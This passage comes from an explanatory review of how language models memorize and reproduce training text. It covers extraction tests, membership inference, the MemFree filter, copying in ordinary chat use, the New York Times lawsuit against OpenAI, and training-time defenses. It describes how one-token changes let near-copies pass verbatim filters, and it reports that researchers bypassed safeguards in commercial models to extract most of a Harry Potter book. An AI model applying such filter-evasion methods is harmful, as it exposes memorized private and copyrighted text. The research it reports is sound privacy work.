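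Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens of a passage and using greedy decoding, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The controls set a false-positive floor of 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token suffixes, the rate fell to 0.74% and the floor to 0.04%. That floor came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

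The 10-token suffixes produced ten times as many matches as the 50-token ones, but weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used exact probabilities to compare the two lengths at the same false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting false positives, they counted 2.64% of passages as memorized using 50-token suffixes and 1.06% using 10-token suffixes.

Cooper and colleagues reply to Liu and colleagues that near-duplicates should count as training data, so many of the "unseen" sequences had in fact been seen. Liu and colleagues' own search supports this, and the two teams disagree less about the facts than about what counts as being in a dataset. The reply is harder to apply to the garbled texts, because a definition that allows only small differences would treat the clean text as unseen, although the model had plainly learned it from the training data.

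### Memorized but practically impossible to extract

Testing a single book requires a different method, because there is no population of passages from which to estimate a false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues paired *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a Dan Brown novel published after the model's cutoff. For every overlapping 50-token passage in both books, they measured the probability the model assigned to it given the 50 tokens before it. They then removed quotations of older material from the newer novel and used the highest probability among its remaining passages as the threshold for memorization.

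Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure was still 55.6%, so the result does not depend on borderline cases. The same method found almost no memorization of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data.

However, the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating a passage that unlikely. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

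Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization than the 2022 one. A passage must clear the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must be almost certain to generate it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies word for word, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. The 12.3% figure is closer to what a determined user could extract than the 68.5% figure, which describes what the model has stored.

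### Proving that a model trained on a text

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book without permission usually can't access the training data or a version of the model trained without the book. Several researchers have proposed membership inference as proof in such cases. Tramèr and three coauthors reject this in a position paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024).

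Their argument concerns false accusations. Suppose that a model predicts the book unusually well. To show that this is suspicious, the author must show that a model trained without the book would rarely do the same:

false-positive rate = Pr(the test accuses the developer | the model trained without the book)

This probability is taken over possible training runs. Estimating it would mean training new models on the developer's data without the book, but the data are secret and the training would cost too much.

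Testing the existing model on other texts does not establish the false-positive rate for the book. If half of all models trained without the book happened to predict it well, but predicted no other unseen text well, the rate estimated from these controls would be zero when the true rate was 50%. Controls written after the training cutoff also differ from older text in topic and style. Controls from just after the cutoff are more similar, but they help only with texts from just before it, and the developer may have collected those sources much earlier.

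Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that unpublished drafts are flawed controls, even though they come from the same author, because publishing a book changes the rest of the web and the drafts don't reflect that change. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about him.

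They accept evidence for which the false-positive rate can be bounded without retraining:

- **Random canaries.** A publisher hides a random string in a web page before release and later checks how the model ranks it among all the strings it could have chosen. If the model never saw the string, its chance of ranking in the top k of n possibilities is at most k/n, whatever the model is like. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody copies or discusses it.
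- **Watermarks.** The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout the text, then tests whether the model's output shows the same preference.
- **Extraction.** The model produces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. Its chance of doing so without training on the passage is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations.

The bound for extraction is the least rigorous, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and the formula treats them all as equally likely. Extraction also cannot identify the source, since a model that reproduces a newspaper article may have trained on a full copy from another website and never on the newspaper's own page.

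Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test uses controls from after the cutoff, a practice the position paper criticizes. That criticism matters little here, because membership can be checked in OLMo 2's public training data, and because exact 50-token matches were so rare among the controls that changes in topic are unlikely to explain the result. It would matter much more for an author with a slight statistical signal from a closed model.

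Later studies mostly support the position paper's doubts about single documents. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks score below 0.7 in practical settings (guessing scores 0.5) and that many individual decisions are no more reliable than a coin flip. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) show that someone who tampers with the training data can make such tests perform well below chance.

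Banaei and colleagues had a nearly identical model that had not trained on the documents, the kind of model the position paper says is missing. Even with it, their main test identified only 3.8% of documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Collections were far easier to detect. With 13 pairs, each made up of an inserted document and a similar one left out at random, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set. They needed 14 pairs when the comparison model had seen the same data in a different order.

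This partly answers the position paper, but it applies only where the training recipe and data are available and the controls are well matched. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that the model was not trained on with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

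## Near-copies, and copying in ordinary use

Developers who cannot stop a model from memorizing text can still check its output before a user sees it. GitHub Copilot, for example, has an option that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, argue that such filters give a false sense of privacy, because even a filter that catches every exact copy can let through text that a reader would recognise as copied. GitHub has not published the details of its filter, so the team built a stricter one, MemFree, and tested it on the GPT-Neo models, whose training data are public.

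### How MemFree works

A simple filter waits until the model has finished, discards any output that matches the training data and runs the model again. This fails when the model is so confident in a memorized passage that it produces the same text every time. MemFree intervenes during generation instead:

1. The program takes the model's most probable next token, as in greedy decoding.
2. The program joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the 10-token sequence in a table of sequences from the training data.
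3. If the table contains the sequence, the program sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most probable token.
4. When a token passes, the program adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

The table is a Bloom filter, which records the sequences without storing their text. To add a sequence, the program computes seven positions from it and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks whether all seven of its bits are 1. This never misses a stored sequence, but it sometimes flags a new one whose bits happen to coincide with those of others. For N sequences and a false-positive rate p, the table needs

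m = −N · ln(p) / (ln 2)²

bits. At the 1% rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. A table for the Pile took 1.6 gigabytes with repeated sequences only, and would have taken 40.5 gigabytes with all of them. The smaller table saves space at little cost, since models mostly memorize repeated text, but it does nothing for a secret that appears once.

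### Close copies that pass the filter

Suppose Dora Quill's advertisement is common enough to be in the table, and each word and the telephone number count as one token each. The model has written "For piano lessons in Elmsworth, please call Dora Quill" and the most probable next token is "on". That would complete a stored 10-token sequence, so MemFree rejects it and the model writes "at". The next token is the telephone number. MemFree allows it because the last ten tokens now include "at" and match nothing in the table. In a longer passage, changing one token in every ten is enough to avoid a match.

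The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced more than 12,000 test passages exactly without the filter and only four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, too rarely to be included in the table used for this test. The filter also made outputs less similar to the original text, especially for heavily repeated passages. But some outputs were still close copies, many of them lists of numbers. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. Often the model substituted a misspelling, a different punctuation mark or "&" for "and", then continued with the memorized text.

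GitHub Copilot's filter also let through memorized code in a slightly different style, and the paper credits Tramèr with the idea of testing this.

MemFree also blocks some ordinary language, such as the full names of laws, which can take up ten tokens. Ippolito and colleagues estimated how much by looking up the reference answers to standard benchmarks. For most tasks, the table flagged little more than the 1% of sequences expected from false positives. Yet over 86% of the reference summaries of research papers and US bills contained at least one flagged sequence. Checking longer sequences would block fewer set phrases but allow more copying.

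### Deciding what counts as a near-copy

To count near-copies, the team used BLEU, a standard score for comparing texts that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many of an output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the original. They called an output approximately memorized if it scored above 0.75. In unfiltered models, they found up to twice as many memorized passages with this test as with the exact-match test of the 2022 scaling study.

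Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by reading examples. In their appendix, they report that every output they inspected above it was clearly memorized, as were some below it. They are more cautious in the main text, where they accept that a human judge might not call every high-scoring output a copy.

The advertisement shows how both kinds of error can arise. The version with "at" scores 0.81, so it counts as a copy. A version that is exact except for a wrong telephone number scores 0.89 and also counts, although it doesn't reveal how to reach Dora Quill. A version with the right number but "ring" in place of "call" scores 0.70 and does not count, because a change in the middle of a sentence breaks up more four-word sequences than a change at the end. BLEU measures shared wording, but for privacy the telephone number may matter much more than the wording around it.

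For this reason, Ippolito and colleagues do not recommend simply switching filters to BLEU, which could block much legitimate text. They still find exact matching useful as a low-compute test for "obvious and undeniable memorization". A long exact match is strong evidence of copying, but text without one may still be copied.

Later work supports their claim that exact tests undercount memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under greedy decoding, Llama 1 13B ends a memorized sentence with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the passage fails the exact-match test. When the model instead samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the exact text about one time in seven, and one of three nearly identical versions more than a third of the time.

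Adding up the probabilities of all such versions is hard, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. The paper's method searches only the most probable continuations, which gives a lower bound on the total and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, it raised the share of sequences that count as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

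Exact matches also make up a shrinking share of the copying that Google finds in its models. *Gemini 2.5* reports 1.5 approximate matches for each exact one in the first Gemma models and 14 in Gemini 1.5. The ratio then rose to about 24 in Gemma 3. Since total rates were falling, exact copying must have fallen faster than approximate copying.

### Copying in answers to ordinary requests

Extraction tests show what a model can reproduce when someone gives it training text to continue, but most people ask for a letter, an essay or an explanation. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) studied how much existing text appears in answers to such requests. They call this non-adversarial reproduction.

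The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks in creative writing, argument and exposition, and gave them to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The developers do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches. For each answer, they measured the share of characters that fell within strings of at least 50 characters found word for word in that text, excluding strings the model could have copied from the prompt. The web text stopped in March 2022 and included no private sources, so the search would have missed some copying.

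The average overlap ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The task mattered more than the model. Expository writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no match. The team also analysed about 73,000 real conversations with older models and found similar rates.

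Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Of the longest matches from nine models, six contained code, although none of the prompts explicitly set a programming task.

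Telling the models to write something entirely original reduced the average from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters, so users who need original text cannot rely on asking for it.

### Memorization or common phrasing

Fifty characters is about eight to ten words, and a match that short may be a coincidence. One matching string from the study was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Another, about the frequency of microwaves, appeared on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap rate counts both kinds. They also found that a small language model predicted matching strings more easily than non-matching ones, in both human writing and model output, so many of the matches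 are probably stock phrases.

To estimate how much overlap is normal, they compared the models' output with human writing on the same tasks. The human texts were stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training cutoffs. In each category, the median human text contained no 50-character match, while the median for models was as high as 7.5% overlap. Human film reviews averaged more than 7% overlap, largely because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

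The comparison shows that chatbots use more existing wording than people do, but not that they memorized all of it. Even if a chatbot had memorized nothing, its formal, conventional prose would match existing text by chance more often than a Reddit comment would.

A second comparison uses only text written by the models. When they wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events from before their training cutoff as for later ones. This points to memorization, though the test used only 20 prompts for each group. The web text also contained no coverage of the later events, so phrases specific to them could not have matched. The strongest evidence for memorization is a few very long matches, which are hard to explain by chance.

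### Newer measurements

The models in that study date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided the problem of unknown training data by using open models. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, they checked 200,000 outputs from three models against their full training text. The largest model was OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters.

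They counted matches of at least 50 tokens, three or four times as long as Aerni and colleagues' minimum. Such matches appeared in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences, 1.4% to 2.8% when they were sentences resembling the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% when they were the openings of training documents. Their data also show why short matches are weak evidence. The prompt sentences did not occur in the training data, yet their matches with it averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and one was 49 tokens long.

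With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a long match, mostly coding exercises and other code. Prompting with training text, the usual test for the worst case, therefore doesn't always produce the most copying. However, these were base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to chatbots without testing them.

The largest sample of real chatbot use comes from a lawsuit by the New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words long.

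This is compatible with the overlap rates of 7% to 15%, because the lawsuit concerns copies of particular publishers' articles, while Aerni and colleagues counted any 50-character string from the web. In its *Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the New York Times asks the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, alleging that the company failed to preserve chat logs. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Unfiltered logs matter because a rate measured after filtering reflects the filter as well as the model. The court had not ruled on the publishers' claims when OpenAI filed its brief in October.

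### Whole books from commercial models

Even if models rarely copy text in ordinary use, a determined person may still extract a lot of it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they report recovering 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only long passages but allowed small differences in wording. They had to bypass safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two.

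The team made extraction more likely by mostly choosing books that another model was known to have memorized heavily, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. They told the developers about the problem 90 days before publishing, and all four models have since had successors. Still, the results show that safeguards in 2025 did not reliably stop widely used products from producing long near-copies.

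### Preventing memorization during training

Some developers now try to stop a model from memorizing text in the first place. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) presents one method, the goldfish loss. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token in a passage. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the score, so the model does not learn to predict them when it trains on that passage. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess may lead it away from the original. Whether a token is skipped depends on the tokens just before it, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps.

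With MemFree, GPT-Neo often returned to the memorized text after a forced change, so a fair test of the goldfish loss must also count near-copies. The developers of Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, ran such a test. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data and later compared the models' continuations with the originals. They used Rouge-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, so one altered word barely lowers it. *Apertus* (2025) reports scores of about 0.18 for both models, no higher than for unrelated books, regardless of how often the passage had appeared or how long the prompt was.

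A low score is meaningful because ordinary training does not produce one. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages after seeing them 128 times. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, though training skipped only 2% of tokens, and they did about as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks. Skipping more tokens slows learning. The 2024 paper found that a model trained with the goldfish loss learned more slowly from the same amount of text, but caught up once it had trained on as many scored tokens as the ordinary model.

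The goldfish loss works less well if a model has already learned the text. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes further training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages. The goldfish loss reduced exact copying to about the level of pages left out of this training, but copying by the larger model rose slightly, probably because it had memorized the skipped tokens earlier. Near-duplicates could cause a similar problem. If two versions of a passage differ just before a skipped token, the program may skip different tokens in each, and the model can learn from one version what the other leaves out. Tests that repeat identical passages would not reveal this problem.

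Google trained *VaultGemma* with differential privacy, whose guarantee covers every possible output, including misspelled, reworded and translated copies. This means no one has to choose a BLEU threshold or anticipate every way of disguising a passage. But the guarantee is weaker for text that is repeated in the training data, even if the repetitions are only near-copies.
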